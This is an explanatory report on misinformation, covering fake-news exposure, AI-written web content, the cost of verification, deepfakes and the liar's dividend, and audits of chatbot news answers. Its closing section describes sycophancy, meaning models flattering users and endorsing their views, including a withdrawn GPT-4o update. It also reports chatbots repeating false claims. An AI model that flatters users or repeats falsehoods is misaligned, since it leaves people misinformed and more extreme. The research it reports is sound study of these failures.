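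Fake sources supplied 5.0% of the political links in all the feeds combined, but 1% of the accounts received 80% of that material. Sharing was even more concentrated, as about 16 accounts, or 0.1%, made almost 80% of the shares. Grinberg and colleagues suspect that many of these accounts were partly automated. Once they set the heaviest users aside, fake sources made up 1.18% of the political links in the average person's feed. They estimated that this person actually saw about ten such links in the last month of the campaign.

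Grinberg and colleagues also found that people who saw a link from a source on their own political side were about as likely to share it whether the source was fake or real. They suggest that fake news may not be more viral than real news. This finding and that of Vosoughi and colleagues could both be right, because the studies made different comparisons. Vosoughi and colleagues compared individual rumours, while Grinberg and colleagues compared fake news sites, which may publish some true stories, with ordinary news outlets.

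Later work found similar concentration. *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* (Iyer, 2024) describes the outsized role of a few "supersharers" around the 2020 election. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) concludes from a review of the evidence that exposure to misinformation is low on average and heaviest among a fringe who seek it out. In one set of studies, untrustworthy sites received between 0.1% and 4.4% of web traffic in the United States, Britain, France and Germany from 2017 to 2021. Americans, meanwhile, estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

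Classifying whole sites overstates exposure to false claims when an unreliable site publishes something true and understates it when a respectable one publishes something false. Budak and colleagues point out that research outside the United States and Western Europe is scarce and that the harm there may be worse. Not everyone accepts their conclusion. Scientific American describes a "vigorous debate" in which a commentary in *Nature* called online misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think.

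Recent figures for individual platforms are higher. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) puts the prevalence of misinformation at 20.1% on TikTok, 11.9% on Facebook, 8.7% on X, 6.8% on YouTube and 6.7% on Instagram. These figures apply to the material the researchers retrieved, which may differ a lot from what an average user sees. The choice of what to retrieve was also the main source of uncertainty, and allowing for it widened the range for TikTok to 12.6%–25.5%.

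Exposure also depends on what people search for. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) examined TikTok searches about breast cancer and found that the wording of a query was strongly associated with how much misinformation it returned. Even queries that explicitly asked for medical information returned some. People with a worrying symptom aren't necessarily part of a political fringe, so the findings about elections may not apply to health.

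### Accurate stories that mislead

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some Facebook posts claimed that the vaccine contained tracking microchips. Others linked to accurate reports that a healthy young person had died after getting vaccinated. In a 2024 paper, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand asked which kind did more to discourage Americans from getting the vaccine. They estimated a story's impact from how many people had seen it and how much it reduced people's intention to get vaccinated.

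Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that unflagged material that encouraged doubts about the vaccine had 46 times the impact of misinformation that fact-checkers had flagged. Flagged stories did more damage per reader, but the unflagged ones, many of them from mainstream news outlets, had a far larger audience (MIT Sloan, 2024). According to VaccineNation, the best predictor of how much a story would discourage readers from getting vaccinated was how strongly it implied that vaccines were a health risk.

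A less persuasive claim can change more minds if it reaches more people. Suppose a false post changes the minds of 2% of its 1 million readers, or 20,000 people. An accurate but alarming headline that changes the minds of only 0.5% of its 100 million readers would sway 500,000.

Counting false posts is therefore a poor way to measure how badly people are misled. It gives a post with ten readers the same weight as one with ten million, and it leaves out accurate stories. If the estimate by Allen and colleagues is right, removing every flagged post would have eliminated only about 2% of the total effect (1 part in 47). The estimate has two weaknesses. Some unflagged stories were probably false ones that fact-checkers had missed, and people don't always do what they say they will.

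The finding also exposes a weakness in the premise, because true claims can spread better than false ones and still leave people with false beliefs if the facts that spread are the alarming ones. A true report of a death after vaccination spread very well, but many readers seem to have drawn a false conclusion from it. To judge the risk, they also needed to know how many people had been vaccinated and how many of them would have died anyway. The effect resembles paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, although a newspaper that reports a death may not intend to mislead anyone.

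### The demand for justifications

Some misleading material finds an audience because people want its conclusion to be true. Williams (2022) observes in *The marketplace of rationalizations* that beliefs can be comforting or socially useful whether or not they are accurate. Believing that your party deserves power, for example, makes you more welcome in it. But people can't adopt a belief just because it would be pleasant or profitable; they need reasons that seem to show it is true.

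Williams argues that when many people want to believe the same thing, commentators, broadcasters and amateur bloggers compete to supply reasons for believing it, in return for money, attention or status. He calls these reasons *rationalizations*. He compares the suppliers to defence lawyers, who have a conclusion to argue for before they look at the evidence and, at their best, find a case that their clients couldn't have put together alone.

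The theory helps explain why so much partisan media is accurate. Readers can't use a story they know is false to justify anything, so selective truth works better. Williams cites research showing that newspapers with mostly Democratic readers gave more coverage to Republican scandals, while those with mostly Republican readers gave more to Democratic ones. He also cites research showing that a newspaper's political slant followed its readers' views rather than its owner's. Outright falsehoods sell mainly to people who already distrust whoever would correct them, which gives suppliers a reason to attack fact-checkers and universities.

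Williams accepts that people sometimes choose sources they agree with because they consider them more reliable, but he notes that partisans will pay to avoid hearing the other side, which is hard to explain if they only want the truth. He also distinguishes beliefs that people want to hold from those they merely happen to hold. For example, many Republican voters changed their minds about trade and foreign policy when Donald Trump changed the party's position, while conservative media kept giving reasons to see Democrats as a threat.

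Williams describes his account as speculative. It fits party politics well but is less convincing for the vaccine headlines, which probably made many readers wary of vaccines even though they had no wish to distrust them. It also can't easily explain why conspiracy believers in *Just the Facts* became less sure of their theories when an LLM answered their evidence in detail. If they had only wanted a justification for what they believed, they could have ignored the answer.

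### Reluctance to share falsehoods

Most people seem unwilling to spread false claims, or at least rarely do. Among people in Grinberg and colleagues' sample who shared political links, only about 6% ever shared one from a fake news source. One likely reason is that people worry about their reputation. Budak and colleagues cite research in which partisans considered how sharing a story would affect theirs. The same concern may explain why debunking had so much more effect than promotion on the mock posts about conspiracy theories. Ugander also points to experiments in which people shared less false news after being encouraged to think about accuracy.

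But the 6% figure may overstate how reluctant people are to share fake news. Many of the other 94% saw few links from fake sources, and people who did see one that fit their views shared it as readily as real news. They may not have recognised the source as unreliable, and so had no reason to worry about being caught sharing something false. Others may not have been thinking about truth. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) argues that people share news for much the same social reasons they gossip, so sharing a story doesn't show that they believe it.

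Concern for reputation can also encourage people to share false stories. A story that embarrasses someone in front of colleagues may earn them approval from fellow partisans. False claims can spread even if most people don't share them. Budak and colleagues cite a study of Facebook in which fake news sites received 2.5% of clicks on links overall, but 7.0% of clicks on links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times. If a small group does most of the sharing, everyone else's reluctance won't stop falsehoods from circulating, though it may keep them from reaching a wider audience.

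### What cheap generation adds

Where demand limits how much false content people read, making it easier to produce should change little. The people who read most of the fake news in 2016 already had more than they could get through, so extra articles would mostly compete for the same reading time. More articles also wouldn't interest people who didn't want to read them in the first place. This reasoning is central to the argument that fears of AI misinformation are overblown.

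Sometimes, however, people want a justification that nobody supplies. Williams notes that good rationalizations are often hard to produce, and in his account a market for them arises only when many people want similar beliefs. His example is a drug addict who wants to believe there is no problem. No newspaper caters to that wish, so the addict has to invent excuses alone.

Suppose a well-researched article costs $200 to write and earns 10 cents per reader. It needs 2,000 readers to break even, so nobody will write one to support a belief that only fifty people want to hold. If an LLM can produce the article for 10 cents, one reader is enough. This would most affect local or personal beliefs, such as a patient's hope that it is safe to stop taking a particular medicine. Cheap generation could also provide ready-made answers to awkward new facts sooner. These predictions come from Williams's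 theory, and they depend on whether the model will produce arguments for what the user wants to hear.

The same fall in costs helps people who want accurate information on subjects too obscure for any journalist to cover. Which use grows faster depends on what people ask for.

Making text easier to produce also doesn't remove the other limit on supply that Williams identifies, which is reputation. People can't easily judge a justification before reading it, so they look for a source they already trust. A new website full of generated articles doesn't have that trust, but a chatbot that someone consults every day may.

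## What cheap, plentiful generated content does to checking and trust

Large numbers of generated articles can bury better articles and use up the time of people who check claims, even if the generated articles go unread and so mislead nobody. This matters for the fifth premise, that true claims reach the people who need them, because people benefit from a true claim only if they can find it and recognise it as true.

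### How much of the web AI writes

According to the most thorough estimate so far, 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that an AI wrote or edited, up from almost nothing before 2022. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. The estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

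Other researchers have counted different kinds of pages. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, looked only at English-language pages. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked at newly published websites. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing firm Graphite, covers new articles written mostly by AI.

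| Study | What it counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

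Estimates disagree partly because of differences in detection methods. For English-only pages, Visokay and colleagues estimate an AI share of 33%, more than three times the figure from Bestvater and colleagues, although both teams used Common Crawl and the same main detector. Visokay and colleagues left out very short pages and corrected for the detector's mistakes, including the AI text it misses, while Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages it flagged. The correction makes a large difference, and its accuracy depends on how well the detector's error rates were measured.

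Detectors are also much less reliable for a single page than for a large sample. Pew Research Center, which published the study by Bestvater and colleagues, found that two versions of the detector agreed on 96% of pages. But most pages are written by people, so two detectors that flagged pages at random, at the same rates, would have agreed on about 90%. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

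AI text is most common on the sites that the fewest people are likely to see. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most connected group and 27.5% of pages in the least connected, which includes small businesses and personal sites. The share was about 6% on American government and university sites, compared with 30% on .com sites.

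### How much of it misleads people

Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the share of AI text on new websites each month and the rate of factual errors, though most of the Americans they surveyed believed there was one. They had only 33 monthly samples, so they could have missed a small effect, and their data end in May 2025.

AI-generated falsehoods now make up nearly a quarter of everything the British charity Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). That share partly reflects what its staff choose to check, because fact-checkers look for claims that might mislead people. But each AI-generated falsehood they check takes time they could have spent on something else.

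Not all of these fakes do much damage. In *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster analysed 112 examples from January 2025 to March 2026, including faked videos and false statements by chatbots. British audiences had seen them tens of millions of times. The researchers judged 94 of them to be substantially misleading, but only 46 to have real potential to cause harm, such as unrest, financial loss or damage to health. These are judgements about possible harm in a sample that wasn't meant to be complete, so they can't show how much harm AI fakes actually did.

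### The cost of making a claim and the cost of checking it

An LLM can write a plausible report of a riot in seconds, but checking whether the riot happened may require finding witnesses, comparing photographs with maps and calling the police. Suppose a false report costs 10 cents to generate and $50 of a journalist's time to check. Someone could then generate 10,000 reports for $1,000, and checking them all would cost $500,000.

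If claims multiply faster than checks, the share that nobody checks grows. The table shows this with invented numbers.

| Invented example | Claims a day | Checks a day | Share unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before cheap generation | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Ten times as many claims | 2,000 | 100 | 95% |
| Ten times as many claims and checks | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Ten times as many claims, twenty times as many checks | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0% |

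The second row probably overstates the problem because it counts every claim equally. If the 100 most popular claims get 80% of the views and checkers check all of those, only 20% of views go to unchecked claims. One check can also cover hundreds of reworded copies of the same story.

AI could lead to the outcomes in the last two rows by making checking easier too. It can search for earlier copies of a picture or recognise that a new post repeats an already refuted claim, and it already writes about half of the notes that appear on X. In a few fields, checking a claim is easier than making it. For example, a computer can verify a mathematical proof written in a formal language, however long the proof took to find. But more computing can't establish what happened on a street last night if nobody reliable was there, so the gap between making claims and checking them will probably last longest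 for news.

AI checkers also make mistakes. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims that were circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation even after Full Fact had published its checks. An AI checker that is often wrong gives other people more claims to check.

### The limit on papers at arXiv

Scientists have already run into this problem at arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators screen submissions but don't verify the results. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators.

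On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris explains that the time needed to write a paper used to set a practical limit on submissions, and moderators had to restrain only the few people who far exceeded it. AI tools have removed that limit, and arXiv describes the cap as a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

The cap didn't reduce total submissions at first. They reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large groups of authors can take turns. A cap per person also won't stop the growth if most of it comes from more people submitting one or two papers each.

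The scientist Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time moderators have, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. Rejected papers count towards the cap, and a careful researcher with three good results gets the same limit as someone posting filler. So the cap protects the moderators partly by delaying true claims. Avasthi accepts that the moderators face a hard problem. Until they can tell good papers from bad ones with less work, any limit they can enforce will probably have this fault.

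### Why fakes weaken real evidence

Easily made fakes can deprive true claims of support even if they fool nobody. *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how. The new odds that a claim is true equal the *prior* odds, which are the odds before the evidence arrived, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

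Suppose 10% of rumours of police violence are true, so the odds that a given rumour is true are 1 to 9. Videos are hard to fake, so one turns up for 80% of the true rumours but only 1% of the false ones. The likelihood ratio is 80, which raises the odds to 80 to 9, so a rumour with a video has about a 90% chance of being true. Now suppose fakes become so easy to make that 20% of false rumours come with a video too. The likelihood ratio falls to 4 and the odds to 4 to 9, or a chance of about 31%. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 rumours.

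| Invented example | When video is hard to fake | When video is easy to fake |
|---|---|---|
| True rumours with a video | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| False rumours with a video | 9 of 900 | 180 of 900 |
| Chance that a rumour with a video is true | 90% (80 of 89) | 31% (80 of 260) |

In the first column, a viewer who believes every rumour with a video is right 80 times and wrong nine times. In the second, a careful viewer believes none of these rumours, and so avoids all the fakes but also fails to believe 80 true reports that each had a genuine video.

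More evidence can make up for the loss. With a ratio of 4 for each video, two independent videos raise the chance to 64% and three raise it to 88%, almost what one video used to achieve. But somebody who can fake one video can fake three from different angles, so the videos have to come from people who aren't working together. A broadcaster that has checked the footage can also vouch for it. Viewers then rely more on who vouches for a video and less on the video itself, which makes it hardest for an unknown witness with a phone to be believed.

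Technical records of where a file came from have a similar limit. They can prove who signed the file but not whether its content is true, according to a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology cited in *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026).

*The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) suggests that people may rationally come to discount digital evidence altogether. Ferrara argues that courts, banks and newsrooms treat some kinds of evidence as informative because that evidence used to be expensive to fabricate. One of his examples is an employee in Hong Kong who transferred large sums in 2024 after a video meeting with faked colleagues. Such cases show a real danger, but they don't show that digital evidence is becoming worthless. It would be rational to ignore videos completely only if a video were just as likely to turn up whether or not the event had happened,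 which is a likelihood ratio of 1.

People can also overestimate how common fakes are, and this can do as much damage as the fakes themselves. If the true ratio is 40, a video should raise the chance in this example to 82%. A viewer who thinks the ratio is 4 will raise it only to 31% and reject good evidence.

### Dismissing real evidence as fake

A politician caught on a real recording can say that AI made it, and this sounds more plausible when everybody knows such fakes exist. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for the benefit a guilty person gets from dismissing real evidence as fake.

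In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians keep more support by falsely calling true stories misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real scandals involving politicians and then read an invented response. Politicians who made this claim kept more support than those who stayed silent or apologised. The claim worked against written reports but mostly failed against video, and it didn't lower people's trust in the media in general.

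The result for video may be out of date. Schiff and colleagues ran their experiments before realistic video generators were widely available, when participants had good reason to think that video was hard to fake. By the reasoning above, denial should work better as that belief weakens. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (2023), by Michael Hameleers and Franziska Marquart, viewers found an authentic video of a political speech less credible when somebody called it misinformation, although their views on the policy didn't change.

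### Whether warnings lower trust in real news

Warnings about fakes can also make people doubt real videos, even when no one is lying about them. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) warned people about *deepfakes*, which are realistic fake recordings of real people, and then showed them political videos. The warnings didn't help people spot manipulated videos, but made them more likely to think the videos they saw were fake, including the real ones.

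Emma Hoes and colleagues found in 2024 that fact-checks, tips for spotting falsehoods and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false claims, but also made people less likely to believe true claims. Their experiments included 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that labelling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. A government that requires labels on all AI-written text may therefore reduce belief in a good deal of accurate text.

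Seeing many false stories seems to damage people's trust in the news more than their judgement. In experiments by Altay, Benjamin Lyons and Ariana Modirrousta-Galian (2024), participants rated sets of headlines, of which between 17% and 83% were false. People who saw more false headlines trusted the news less afterwards, but they were no worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *The Verification Crisis*, cite experimental evidence that political deepfakes mainly leave people uncertain, and that this uncertainty reduces trust in news.

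People can trust the news less and still turn to reliable sources more often. Filipe Campante and colleagues (2025) worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which showed some of its readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Those readers trusted the news, including the newspaper, slightly less, but their daily visits to its website rose by 2.5% in the following days. Five months later, they were also slightly more likely to still subscribe. This fits the idea that people rely more on a source's reputation when they can't judge a picture for themselves. But all the participants already read a respected newspaper, and people who trust no outlet may react differently.

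### The case that the fears are overblown

*Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), by Felix Simon, Altay and Hugo Mercier, is the best-known statement of the sceptical case. It examines the fears that AI will make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader.

They answer the first by arguing that demand and attention limit misinformation more than supply does, as the low and concentrated exposure to fake news on Twitter in 2016 suggests. Data from Graphite also supports this. It reports that AI-written articles largely don't appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers, and suggests that this is why their share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025.

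On quality, Simon and colleagues point out that people could already make convincing fakes with photo-editing software or attach a false caption to a real picture. Many successful falsehoods are crude, because people accept them for reasons other than polish. Honest publishers can also use AI to improve their work, and they have much larger audiences. As for tailoring, the sender needs to know something about the reader and get the message in front of them, as well as write it, and evidence that tailored political messages work much better than general ones was weak.

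Altay, Mercier and Alberto Acerbi also argued in 2022 that efforts to make people reject falsehoods can do little good where falsehoods are rare. Suppose 95 of every 100 news items someone reads are accurate. If a warning makes that person reject an extra 5% of the accurate items, they reject nearly five true items, about as many as the total number of false ones. On this view, alarm about AI fakes could do more harm than the fakes themselves.

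The argument about supply is strong for articles and posts that compete for readers, but since 2023 people have also been turning to chatbots for help. Chatbots don't have to compete for attention in the same way, and the experiments on persuasion show that conversations with them can change minds. The argument is also mainly about whether people will believe false things. It applies less to whether they will stop believing true ones, which requires only that they know fakes exist.

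Real footage can also be scarce for a while. In the first hours after an attack, for example, millions of people want to see what happened and there may be hardly any real video, so a generated one meets a demand that real footage can't yet meet.

### Elections and conflicts since 2024

Evidence from elections has mostly supported the sceptics. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told them not to vote, and Biden won anyway. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from that year and found that half weren't meant to deceive. They judged that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Simon and Altay reviewed the evidence again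 in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and still concluded that AI had little effect on the results.

Fakes have become better and more common since then, but there is still no clear case of one deciding a national election. Three days before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake falsely announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn (Newswav's *UK democracy under 'immense strain'*). Connolly won, but the video may still have changed some votes, and in a closer race a few might have been enough to change the result. In June 2026, Full Fact still considered the misleading use of genuine information more common than fabrication (Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026)). A poll for the same report found that only 3% of people in Britain find it very easy to tell whether an online video is real.

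The record is worse for violent events, when people want news before anyone can confirm it. After the murder of three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, false rumours about the attacker helped set off riots. Hello Rayo's *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* quotes a report that AI-generated news sites, which earn money from advertising, helped spread the falsehoods. People were also spreading the same rumours themselves, so it is hard to say how much the sites contributed.

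During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking service, found that the three most popular fake videos together had more than 100 million views. AI is often only one of several ways to supply a fake. Full Fact's *Culture & Society* page describes posts about attacks on Riyadh airport that used both AI-generated footage and an old, real video of Dubai airport. People also reuse old fakes. In October 2026, people shared a generated clip of a mushroom cloud, which had been circulating since 2025, as evidence of Ukrainian military losses (Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026)).

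People also make the opposite error and reject something real. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had created the crowd in a genuine photograph of a Kamala Harris rally. Since BBC Verify began to focus on AI content in June 2025, its checks have been split roughly evenly between exposing fakes and confirming real footage, according to Prospect's *Why journalism is our best defence against confidently wrong AI* (2025). Much of the work that fakes create for checkers is therefore defending true claims that might once have needed no defence.

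Prospect also describes a case in which a chatbot's error cast doubt on real footage. In October 2025, someone who doubted news footage of a large anti-Trump protest in Boston asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, whether it was authentic. Grok wrongly identified it as footage from 2017. Right-wing commentators then accused the protesters of lying about the size of the crowd, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the accusation.

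## When people ask an AI instead of weighing sources

A chatbot that someone already trusts can settle a question for them in a single reply. Whether that reply gives them true claims, as the fifth premise requires, depends on which sources the chatbot uses and how its developers trained it to use them.

### How many people get answers this way

Most Americans don't get news from chatbots, though the share who do is growing. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never did. About half of adults use chatbots, but by mid-October only 8% had used one for information about the 2026 elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

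Far more people see AI answers without asking for them, because search engines now show a summary above the links. Eddy (2026) found in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of American adults see these summaries at least sometimes. The share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year, though some of that rise may come from people noticing them more. Summaries probably matter more for this premise than chatbots do, since they reach people who would never choose to ask an AI.

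### How often answers about the news are wrong

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the largest international test. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged whether each answer was accurate, was supported by its sources, separated opinion from fact and gave enough context.

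The journalists found significant problems in 45% of the answers, though these weren't all inaccuracies. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* lists serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

The questions included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which gave the assistants another way to fail. The raters worked for organisations that compete with AI summaries for readers. The assistants were also improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier study to 37%.

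In a later study, Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI also reported that 90% of election answers failed, but that figure also includes answers its graders considered biased or poorly sourced.

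NewsGuard runs a harsher test, asking chatbots about false claims already in circulation in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone who wants help spreading it. In *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (NewsGuard, 2025), ten chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts they refused to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims*. The result is more mixed than NewsGuard's headline, because the share of prompts the chatbots answered without repeating the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%.

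| NewsGuard's test | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not answer | 31% | 0% |
| Refuted the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated it, as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

Chatbots both refuted and repeated more falsehoods than before. The last row shows that they also became less reliable when they did answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change partly to web access, which made the chatbots more accurate on some prompts but exposed them to bad pages on others. According to The Decoder, Perplexity, which searches the web for its answers, went from refuting every false claim to repeating almost half of them, while Claude repeated 10%.

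NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at a little over 28% across 11 chatbots in January 2026. Each test uses only ten claims, so a few unusually obscure ones can change the result a lot. Two of the three kinds of prompt push the chatbot towards the falsehood, so an ordinary user should expect much lower rates. Results also vary by language. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) reports failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, though it counts refusals as failures.

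### Questions about how to vote

Voting rules are a good test of AI answers because the correct answer is usually on an election office's website, and a mistake can keep someone from voting. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, asked seven AI products common questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

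The quality of the answers depended more on the product than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. In Spanish, 32% of the voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

NPR asked the companies about these findings for *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic replied that the researchers had reached Claude partly through an interface for software developers, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The researchers said they had compared it with the ordinary website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) also describes NPR's own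 test, in which four of five chatbots first declined to recommend candidates, then listed some for a voter to consider. OpenAI objected that few voters use ChatGPT that way.

Chatbots had the most trouble with local details. The Washington Post examined 3,000 AI-written voter guides. Wilkins (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* that chatbots given an exact address failed to find its congressional district 48% of the time. When they did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time, so they named the correct district only about 41% of the time overall.

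AI answers can fail voters in ways that error rates don't measure. In *Inaccuracies, omissions, and bullshit*, Jang, McGregor and Neill (2026) examined answers that ChatGPT-4o mini gave in the last two weeks before the 2024 election, and concluded that it largely failed to provide accurate and reliable information. Besides plain errors, they found hedging, omissions and "bullshit", philosophers' term for statements made without concern for whether they are true. But 4o mini was a small, cheap model even in 2024, so the study is a better guide to the kinds of failure than to how often they happen now.

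In early 2024, Gemini got nearly two thirds of a set of election questions wrong, and Meta's Llama 2 described a nonexistent service for voting by text message in California (Fortune, 2024). By August 2026, States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found ChatGPT and Google's AI more accurate than before, but still incomplete and inconsistent. Chatbots have improved partly because more of them now search the web. In Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief* (2026), models gave up-to-date answers about the governor's race when they searched. Without a search, some discussed a candidate's 2020 presidential campaign and had no information that he was running for governor.

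### Why AI answers might favour expert opinion

Whether people end up worse informed by asking an AI depends on what they would otherwise have read, so an audit can't show this just by finding errors. A chatbot that gets 14% of its answers wrong will leave someone worse informed if they would otherwise have gone to the election office's website, but it will help someone who would have believed a rumour on Facebook.

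Optimists expect the help to outweigh the harm because of how developers build these systems. Developers train a model on a huge range of text. The textbooks, encyclopedias and journals in it mostly agree about settled questions, while people who reject their answers often disagree with one another. Later training rewards correct answers. Developers also have a commercial reason to care about accuracy, because lawyers and engineers use the same model that answers questions about vaccines, and they will stop paying if its answers are made up. Since a general-purpose model has to serve nearly everybody, its developer has less to gain than a partisan broadcaster from pleasing one faction.

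The philosopher Dan Williams and others think AI could therefore move public opinion closer to expert opinion. Chatbots can also explain a point five times, at any hour and in words the person understands, which few experts have time to do. The psychologist David Rand told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that chatbots are "just good clear explainers". Before a school board election, he gave a chatbot an hour-long video of a campaign forum, which few voters would have watched in full, and asked which candidates best matched his views.

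The best evidence for this view comes from *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In randomised experiments with 2,858 people, those who looked into political issues with a chatbot came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones. They learned about as much as people who searched the web. On this evidence, switching from web search to chatbots leaves people neither better nor worse informed on average, at least when they are trying to learn.

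The larger benefit would go to people who otherwise wouldn't have searched, or would have searched badly. An accurate summary at the top of a results page could reach many people who never see a correction on X, and the main weakness of corrections was that they reached too few people. Nobody seems to have measured this benefit.

The argument also works only where there is a consensus for a model to learn. Researchers at Washington State University asked free versions of ChatGPT whether research supported particular hypotheses, and about 80% of the answers were correct, where guessing would score 50%. The university's *AI gets a D* reports little improvement between 2024 and 2025, and sometimes different answers to the same question. Experts who agree can still be wrong, and a model that follows them will spread their mistakes.

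### Agreeing with the user

Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people like to be agreed with. This leads to *sycophancy*, in which models tend to tell users what they want to hear. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic showed that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer human raters preferred. Raters sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one.

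A developer can make a model more sycophantic without meaning to. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun flattering users and endorsing their bad ideas. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as thumbs-up clicks from users. In its trials before release, people had seemed to like the new version.

People may not notice a chatbot's bias when it agrees with them. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) had more than 3,000 people discuss political topics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. The agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and left them more certain. People preferred these chatbots and thought they were unbiased, but thought the challenging ones were biased.

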